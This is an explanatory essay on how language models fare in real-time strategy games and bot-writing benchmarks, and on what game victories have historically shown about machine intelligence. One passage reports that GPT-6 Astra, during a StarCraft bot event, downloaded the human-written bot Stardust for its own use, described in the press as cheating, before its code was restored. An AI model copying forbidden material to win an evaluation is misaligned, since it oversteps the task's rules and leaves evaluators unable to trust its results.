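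*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) pauses the game whenever a model is working, so the results reflect the model's decisions and not its speed. It tested models on *Beyond All Reason*, a real-time strategy game with far larger armies than StarCraft II, and gave them pictures of the map as well as text. The models still struggled in situations that people handled successfully, particularly when they had to work with allies or face several opponents, so slowness is not their only problem.

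Kim, Ahn and colleagues also let the model plan further ahead. The model divides its army into groups and gives each one a chain of conditional orders, so a group can move on to its next order without the software querying the model again. The software requests a new plan early if certain critical events occur. The model therefore makes fewer decisions during a game, but it has to predict what its groups will need.

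### Beginners at 13 actions per minute

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (September 2026) keeps the game running while the models think. It reports 171 matches between language model agents in the original StarCraft with its expansion, Brood War. That number is consistent with 19 systems each playing every other once. Some systems were the same model with different settings for how much to reason before acting. The table shows nine of the systems.

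| Model | Reasoning effort | Wins in 18 games | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | extra high | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra | medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | one setting | 15 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Astra | low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| 5.6 Sol | medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| 5.6 Sol | low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | one setting | 12 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
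| 5.6 Sol | extra high | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| 5.6 Luna | low | 9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |

OpenAI's Astra won all 18 games at its extra-high setting while making about 13 actions per minute. A system with an 85% chance of winning each game would win all 18 about 5% of the time, so Astra's lead over the field as a whole is fairly certain. The order of its three settings is less certain, because each pair of systems apparently played only once.

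The three reasoning settings of 5.6 Sol won 11, 12 and 13 games, a difference well within chance, and Astra did best at its slowest setting. These results give little support to Swerdlow's suggestion that time lost to reasoning may explain why lower settings sometimes did better. Among these systems, the quality of the commands seems to have mattered more than their number.

Long pauses clearly decided some games, however. Astra and other OpenAI models often sent a single worker to harass the enemy base. This worked surprisingly well because the opposing model could spend dozens of seconds reasoning about the worker while doing nothing else. In the most extreme case, xAI's Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit.

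Even the leaders had weak economies. A player starts with four workers and could have 28 after five minutes if its main building produced workers without a break. Players also need minerals for other things, but Astra had only about 15 workers at that point, Fable 17 and Grok 7. Grok also had 537 unspent minerals, enough for ten more workers.

The models also coordinated poorly. OpenAI's models often divided the work among separate copies of themselves, one for the economy, one for production and one for the army. These copies shared little information, so the one controlling the army sent each new soldier into battle alone while the others planned a larger force. Skynet had made the same mistake against Vinyals in 2011. When Swerdlow gave the copies some direction during a game, they worked together much better.

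Fable more often built up its economy and technology. It won one game with mutalisks, the flying units that Overmind had used in 2010. In another game, it had advanced buildings but too small an army, and Opus 5 overran it.

Swerdlow judged that none of the systems played above beginner level and that a beginner who built defensive towers beside the enemy base would beat them all. This is an observer's opinion, not the result of matches against beginners, but the small armies, unspent money and unanswered raids are consistent with it. The win rates show only how the models compare with each other.

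### One hour to write a bot

A language model that writes a bot can do all its reasoning before the game starts. The finished program reacts within a fraction of a second and can control every unit at once. Language models are also much better at programming than at following a fast game.

An earlier test, LLM Skirmish, had models write code for a simpler strategy game based on Screeps, which people also play by programming. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 games, but its opponents were programs written by other language models, so the result does not show how it compared with human programmers.

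McPheeters (2026) published the first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* on September 26. In this benchmark, a language model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays the Protoss race in Brood War. The model starts with a program that only mines, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two libraries that human developers also use, one for analysing maps and one for simulating battles. It can compile its bot, play practice games and read reports on them. Each model makes five separate attempts because the results vary.

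McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, changed much of this test on October 15.

| | September version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10 | 9 |
| Other bots | 9 competitive, 3 demonstration | 10 competitive, 3 demonstration |
| Do the models' bots play each other? | yes | no |
| Games against each opponent | 6 | 18 |
| Software around the model | the same for all | each developer's own coding tool |
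| Reasoning effort | high | highest available |
| Score | scaled estimate based on Elo | plain win rate |
| Result | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 about equal | GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead |

In September, McPheeters fitted an Elo rating to each bot from all the games, then used it to estimate the bot's average win rate G against the 12 other bots. The score was

100 × (G − G_weakest) / (G_strongest − G_weakest),

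where the weakest was a demonstration bot and the strongest was Stardust, a leading hand-written bot. As a made-up example, suppose the model's bot has a G of 40%, the weakest bot 16% and Stardust 88%. The score is then 100 × 24/72, or 33. In the October version, a bot that won 40% of its games would simply score 40.

The old ratings depended on which language models took part. Of the 61 opponents each bot faced, 49 were bots written by language models, so adding or removing a model could shift every bot's rating. Elo also cannot represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which often occur among StarCraft bots. Switching to a fixed group of opponents makes later results easier to compare, but it means the difference between the September and October scores doesn't measure how much a model improved, especially since the software and reasoning effort changed too.

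In October, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 37 and 39, behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. These scores include games against three demonstration bots among the 13 opponents. If a model with a score of 38 won every game against those three, it won only about 19% against the other ten, competitive bots, since (13 × 38 − 3 × 100)/10 = 19.4.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, 6.1 Sol and Gemini began playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. With only nine models, this pattern does not prove that harder practice caused the better results. A model that programs better may have a working bot sooner and so have more time to test it.

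### The bots that models could not beat

Astra won only 7% of its games against the three best hand-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That is about 19 wins in 270 games, since each of the five attempts played 18 games against each opponent. A 7% win rate corresponds to an Elo deficit of about 450 points.

Stardust plays Protoss and, like the models' bots, is written in C++. Bruce Nielsen's *Stardust* lists a library for analysing maps and a modified one for simulating battles. StarSkirmish supplies the same two to the models, so the difference between Stardust and their bots is mainly in what Nielsen built on top of the libraries. Stardust's public code has gone through more than 2,100 recorded changes, whereas each model worked on its bot for an hour. Nielsen had already written Locutus, another of the bots in StarSkirmish. In 2018 other entrants submitted so many slightly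 altered copies of Locutus to tournaments that he now requires permission before anyone enters a copy of Stardust.

Copying also became a problem for StarSkirmish. In a separate event in early October, Astra downloaded Stardust for its own use, and McPheeters restored an earlier version of Astra's code before letting it continue, according to Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026).

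Europa Press reported that Astra then beat the rest of the event's top-level bots except one called Pluto. It is hard to tell how convincing those wins were without the number of games, but they suggest that the 7% from the October benchmark is not a fixed limit. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) recounts that two days later, McPheeters confirmed Astra had ended with a record of 0–1000, presumably against Pluto.

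According to its developers' page, Pluto is a single neural network that learned to play all three races by self-play and controls both macro and micro. Nobody wrote its strategy by hand, though press reports described it as a human-made bot. It chooses an action every six updates, or four times a second, and needs only about 15 milliseconds on a modern graphics card for each choice. It also chooses its openings based on its record against each opponent, much as UAlbertaBot did. If Pluto was the opponent in the 1,000 losses, the model that led the StarSkirmish benchmark later that month could not beat a purpose-built learning system.

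### What the bot-writing test leaves out

The one-hour limit is the most obvious restriction. McPheeters noted in September that leading models benefit from working longer and planned versions that would allow it. Human developers have had years, so the 7% does not measure how well a model could do with comparable time.

Other conditions make the test easier than a normal bot tournament. All games are Protoss against Protoss on three two-player maps, whereas a tournament bot has to prepare for three races and more maps. The models can also practise against all 13 bots that later determine their score, which Facebook's team could not do before the 2018 contest. A high score in StarSkirmish could therefore come partly from strategies that beat these 13 bots but would fail against a new one.

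The opponents are also bots, not professionals. Nielsen built Stardust mainly to win tournaments against other programs, and it appeared three years after Song beat the best bots of 2017 by 4–0. That match does not show how Stardust would do against a professional today, and beating Stardust would not prove that a language model's bot plays at champion level.

The October version appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then, so its results don't include their latest models.

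### Musk's proposed match with Grok 5

No language model has yet been publicly tested against a top professional team in a comparable game. On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed that xAI's Grok 5 play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026 (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). League of Legends is a five-a-side game much like Dota 2.

According to GameRevolution, Musk's conditions were that Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with normal eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a human. These conditions are stricter than OpenAI Five's in 2019, when the program received the state of the game directly as data. They would also rule out writing a bot that reads the game's memory, so Grok would have to interpret a moving picture and act on it within a fraction of a second.

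Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, agreed to the match and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, offered to discuss it. As of early December 2026, no news outlet had reported that the match took place.

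## What victories at games have measured

Musk's proposed match for Grok 5 follows a tradition that began with chess. For decades AI researchers have tested programs against human champions, and many have taken the results as evidence about machine intelligence in general. Whether a win supports that conclusion depends on what the program needed in order to win.

### Why researchers chose games

Chess was the favourite test for decades, partly for technical reasons, as the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* Shannon liked chess because its moves and goal are exactly defined, and because it seemed neither trivial nor hopeless. Checkers and Go also have exact rules, but chess had advantages that came from its players. They had long recorded games in a standard notation, so researchers could test a program on thousands of openings,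 old games and endgame puzzles. They also held regular tournaments and had numerical ratings. Dr. Dobb's recommended chess as a yardstick for AI because the same rating can describe a person and a program.

Experiments with chess programs also needed little hardware. In 1976 a chess program for home computers fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory, and thousands of amateurs soon experimented with programs of their own. Researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable way to show steady progress. Showing progress mattered in the 1970s, when the Lighthill Report, a critical British review, led to cuts in AI funding.

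Matches against people also attracted attention. American and Soviet programs played each other during the Cold War, and from 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 to the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, suspected that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he recalled telling a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, how a student's chess program could help with recognising complex patterns. The manager accepted this but asked that the dissertation not mention the agency's support.

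Chess was also prestigious, which the Computer History Museum traces to a philosophical tradition that ranked logic and mathematics above physical, emotional and social abilities. People who thought of intelligence mainly as logic had good reason to see chess as a test of it.

### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time for chess by calling the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is easy to keep and breeds quickly, and because much of what they learn from it applies to other species. If the comparison is right, work on chess programs should teach researchers something about other tasks.

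McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft that chess programming had become more like a sport and a business. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he compared the field to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for races, which would mainly have produced "very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy's review named three human methods that chess programs did not use. People consider only a few promising moves, whereas from about 1969 the leading programs examined every move. People also notice when a move fails for the same reason it failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program also did this, but later ones rejected the same bad moves millions of times. Finally, people divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and consider how the parts affect each other.

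To show why this last method matters, McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought that people would play almost as well on it but that programs could no longer search deeply. If the wide board allowed 140 moves per turn instead of 35, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search that reaches 8 plies on a normal board would reach fewer than 6 in the same time.

Ensmenger also thinks minimax search crowded out other research. It was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with every new computer. He overstates this last advantage when he says performance rose in proportion to computing speed. Each extra ply takes about six times as much work, so doubling the speed adds only about 0.4 plies. Even so, researchers could count on each generation of hardware to improve their results without a new idea, which other approaches didn't guarantee.

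Go provided a partial test of McCarthy's complaint. He was right that Go programs would have to concentrate on a few moves, which AlphaGo did with its policy network. But he thought that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo's developers never wrote a procedure for this, though its networks may have learned something similar. Chess became useful to researchers again once they stopped relying on hand-written evaluation. Kasparov, writing in *Science* about AlphaZero, argued that the game was still a laboratory for studying thought.

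### Forecasts and outcomes

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known early forecast. According to Simon (1998), they presented it at a conference in 1957 and published it the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints part of the text. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. At the time, one computer played a fair game of checkers and several knew the basics of chess.

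Experts on Go were more cautious. McCarthy explained in 1997 why Go programs were weak but did not say when they would improve. In 2011 Ensmenger accurately put the best programs at the level of an advanced amateur, five years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected more precise forecasts by surveying 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016. For each milestone, a random subset of the researchers estimated when it would become feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to. The dates in the table for 2016 are medians.

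| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | by 1967 | first match win over a champion in 1997; superhuman around 2005 |
| 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | by 1967 | decades late |
| 1997 | Strong Go programs, which would need to divide the board into parts | no date | AlphaGo won in 2016 without a hand-written method for this |
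| 2016 | Beat the best StarCraft II players using video of the screen | mid-2022 | not shown |
| 2016 | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | early 2025 | probably feasible by 2020 |
| 2016 | Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | early 2034 | not shown |
| 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | reached far earlier |
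| 2016 | Routinely produce and prove publishable theorems without help | late 2059 | partly reached |

Simon and Newell's prediction for chess was about thirty years too early, even if Deep Blue's short match counts as fulfilling it. The 2016 researchers' prediction for Atari games was too late. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, judged that DeepMind's Agent57 had probably reached the milestone they were forecasting, because it beat the human baseline on all 57 games of a standard test. The test's designers had picked most of those games at random.

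### What the StarCraft question asked

The survey asked when a program would "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" and added the condition "given a video of the screen". The published paper's list of milestones breaks off after "at least 50", probably because its typesetting software treats a percent sign as the start of a comment. People who read only the paper therefore missed the condition about video.

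The median answer was six years, or mid-2022. It came from only 24 researchers, the smallest group for any milestone.

No AlphaStar result met these terms, because every version received lists of units instead of playing from video. The casual games at BlizzCon against Serral, a former world champion, came closest to meeting the other condition.

The definition of "feasible" leaves some doubt, because DeepMind might have been able to build a system that met both conditions within a year if it had tried, though nobody has shown that it could. In 2020 Grace considered the milestone close but not exactly resolved as stated, and no public evidence since then has settled the question.

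Under a looser standard, the forecast was too cautious. AI Impacts dates superhuman play from AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa, which would put the milestone only two and a half years after the survey, although that was not a long, fair match.

### Skill at one game and general ability

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that a program's win shows skill at one task and little else. People naturally infer broader abilities from a win because that inference works for human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are useful elsewhere too. In 1973 Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves. Chollet replied that humans use these abilities to play chess, but a machine can bypass them.

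According to Chollet, developers can raise a program's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. His example is a program that stores situations with good responses and, in a new situation, returns the response stored with the most similar one. With enough examples, such a program could play any video game well without becoming better at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

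The 2016 survey estimated that AlphaGo had played 100 million games against itself and that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. By Chollet's definition, Lee was probably the more intelligent player even though he lost. The ratio exaggerates the difference between them because Lee, unlike AlphaGo, started with a person's knowledge of the world, but Chollet's definition accounts for such prior knowledge.

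Some of Chollet's evidence was weaker. He wrote that ordinary players found ways to beat OpenAI Five reliably within days, but the published totals do not confirm this. He also noted that AlphaZero had found no use outside board games, but DeepMind has since used versions of its method in AlphaTensor (2022), which found faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaProof (2024), which found formal mathematical proofs.

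Those later uses support the main reply to Chollet's argument. Richard Sutton, who developed the learning rule behind TD-Gammon, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, and that the general methods of search and learning keep overtaking those programs as computers get faster. His examples include chess and Go. AlphaZero fits this pattern well, because nearly the same system learned chess, shogi and Go.

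One way to test both arguments is to identify which parts of each program were also used in programs for other tasks and which parts its developers supplied specifically for its game.

| Program | General method | Supplied for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Chinook | alpha-beta search | 25 features with hand-set weights, 60,000 opening positions, endgame databases |
| TD-Gammon | temporal-difference learning, self-play | hand-made features, a formula for doubling |
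| Deep Blue | alpha-beta search | chips that recognised about 8,000 patterns, an opening book, endgame databases |
| AlphaZero | self-play with guided search | exact rules, a suitable description of the board and moves |
| OpenAI Five | self-play | rewards for collecting resources, hand-written rules for buying items, a reduced game |
| AlphaStar | imitation, reinforcement learning, a league | 971,000 human games, human strategies to follow, a network designed around lists of units |

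The game-specific part of the programs shrank greatly from Deep Blue to AlphaZero, as Sutton's argument predicts. It grew again in StarCraft, because AlphaStar relied heavily on human games. AlphaZero also needed an exact simulator in which it could play millions of games and always learn who had won. Board games provide this, and so do formal proofs, because a computer can check each step, but most practical tasks do not.

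The trained programs transferred to other games much less well than the methods behind them. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go, and DeepMind trained a separate AlphaStar network for each StarCraft race. Chollet is therefore right that a program's win at one game does not show that it can do other tasks. Sutton's argument is about research methods, which did carry over, though developers still had to adapt them to each new game.

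### Moved goalposts and poor tests

AI researchers have long complained that critics change the standard whenever a program meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who said of each success that it was not thinking. As early as 1950, Shannon wrote that if a machine could play chess well, people would have to either accept that machines might think or narrow their idea of thinking.

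The complaint is fair when people agree to a test and then reject the result only because a machine passed it. It is less fair when the result reveals a flaw in the test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said of Deep Blue, "My God, I used to think chess required thought". He had changed his mind about what chess measures because he now believed that a machine could play well without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. (Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, but the article he cites is from 1996, the year before Deep Blue won the match.)

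Other critics of Deep Blue applied a standard from 1958, when Newell, Simon and their colleague Clifford Shaw wrote that a chess program should find good moves for the right reasons. They valued such a program as a way to simulate human thought. Programmers abandoned that aim because it did not help them win tournaments.

Supporters of AI also drew unjustified conclusions from games. In 1973 Simon and William Chase wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual activity. This was a poor test because it assumed that a machine would have to play chess as people do. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, mocked chess programs and then lost to one called MacHack. AI researchers publicised the defeat widely, although Dreyfus had never claimed to be a strong player and the game had no bearing on his broader criticism.

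The dispute over AlphaStar's speed shows how hard it can be to tell a fair objection from a standard that changes after the fact. A reader who commented on Korzekwa's article noted that critics could keep finding advantages. If AlphaStar were slower, they could object to its perfect clicks, and if it had to use a virtual mouse, they could object that it took in the whole screen at once. Some of these demands might be excessive, but at least the objection about how AlphaStar saw the game was not new, because the 2016 survey had specified play from video well before AlphaStar's first match.

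### Open mathematical problems and beginner StarCraft

In 2026, AI models have solved open problems in mathematics, but models of the same generation play Brood War like beginners. Swerdlow found that even the two strongest in the September test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, could not defend against simple attacks.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected the opposite order. Their median forecast was six years for StarCraft and 43.4 years for mathematical research. The comparison is imperfect because the StarCraft question allowed any kind of program, and AlphaStar came much closer to meeting it than language models have. The research milestone also required a machine to choose its own theorems and to work routinely without help, so solving problems that people have posed meets only part of it. Still, the respondents clearly misjudged the relative difficulty of the two tasks.

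Several differences between the tasks probably contribute. A mathematical problem does not change while a model thinks, and the model can write down its reasoning in the form it handles best. It can also fail many times, because one correct proof is enough. In StarCraft, a player loses units in a failed attack, and the opponent keeps building whenever the player pauses. Speed is only part of the explanation, since language models also made poor decisions in a strategy game that paused while they thought.

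Models do better at StarCraft when they write a bot in advance, because this draws on their programming skill. But even the best model in McPheeters's test rarely beat the strongest human-written bots.

Chollet's argument that winning at chess does not prove general ability also implies that playing Brood War badly does not rule it out. The poor results do show that skill in mathematics has not carried over to a fast game with hidden information, at least under the conditions tested so far.

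### One game as a scale of progress

Chess results alone would show AI making great progress until about 2005, after which no human could compete with it. Judging AI by how well language models play Brood War would suggest that progress has barely started. Neither measure would have shown the advances in mathematics.

How hard a game is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a program. In 2016 the median respondent to a survey expected that within three years programs would outplay the best people at new levels of Angry Birds, a simple game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Grace noted in 2020 that this had not happened, although programs had by then beaten champions at Go.

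Game results are more informative when they include the resources a program used to win. McCarthy proposed chess tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that better ideas would count for more than faster hardware. Chollet wanted tests to control for built-in knowledge and training data, and to use tasks that a system's developers had not seen in advance.

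Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to measure learning more directly. It had models play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and checked whether they improved. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that they did. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date.
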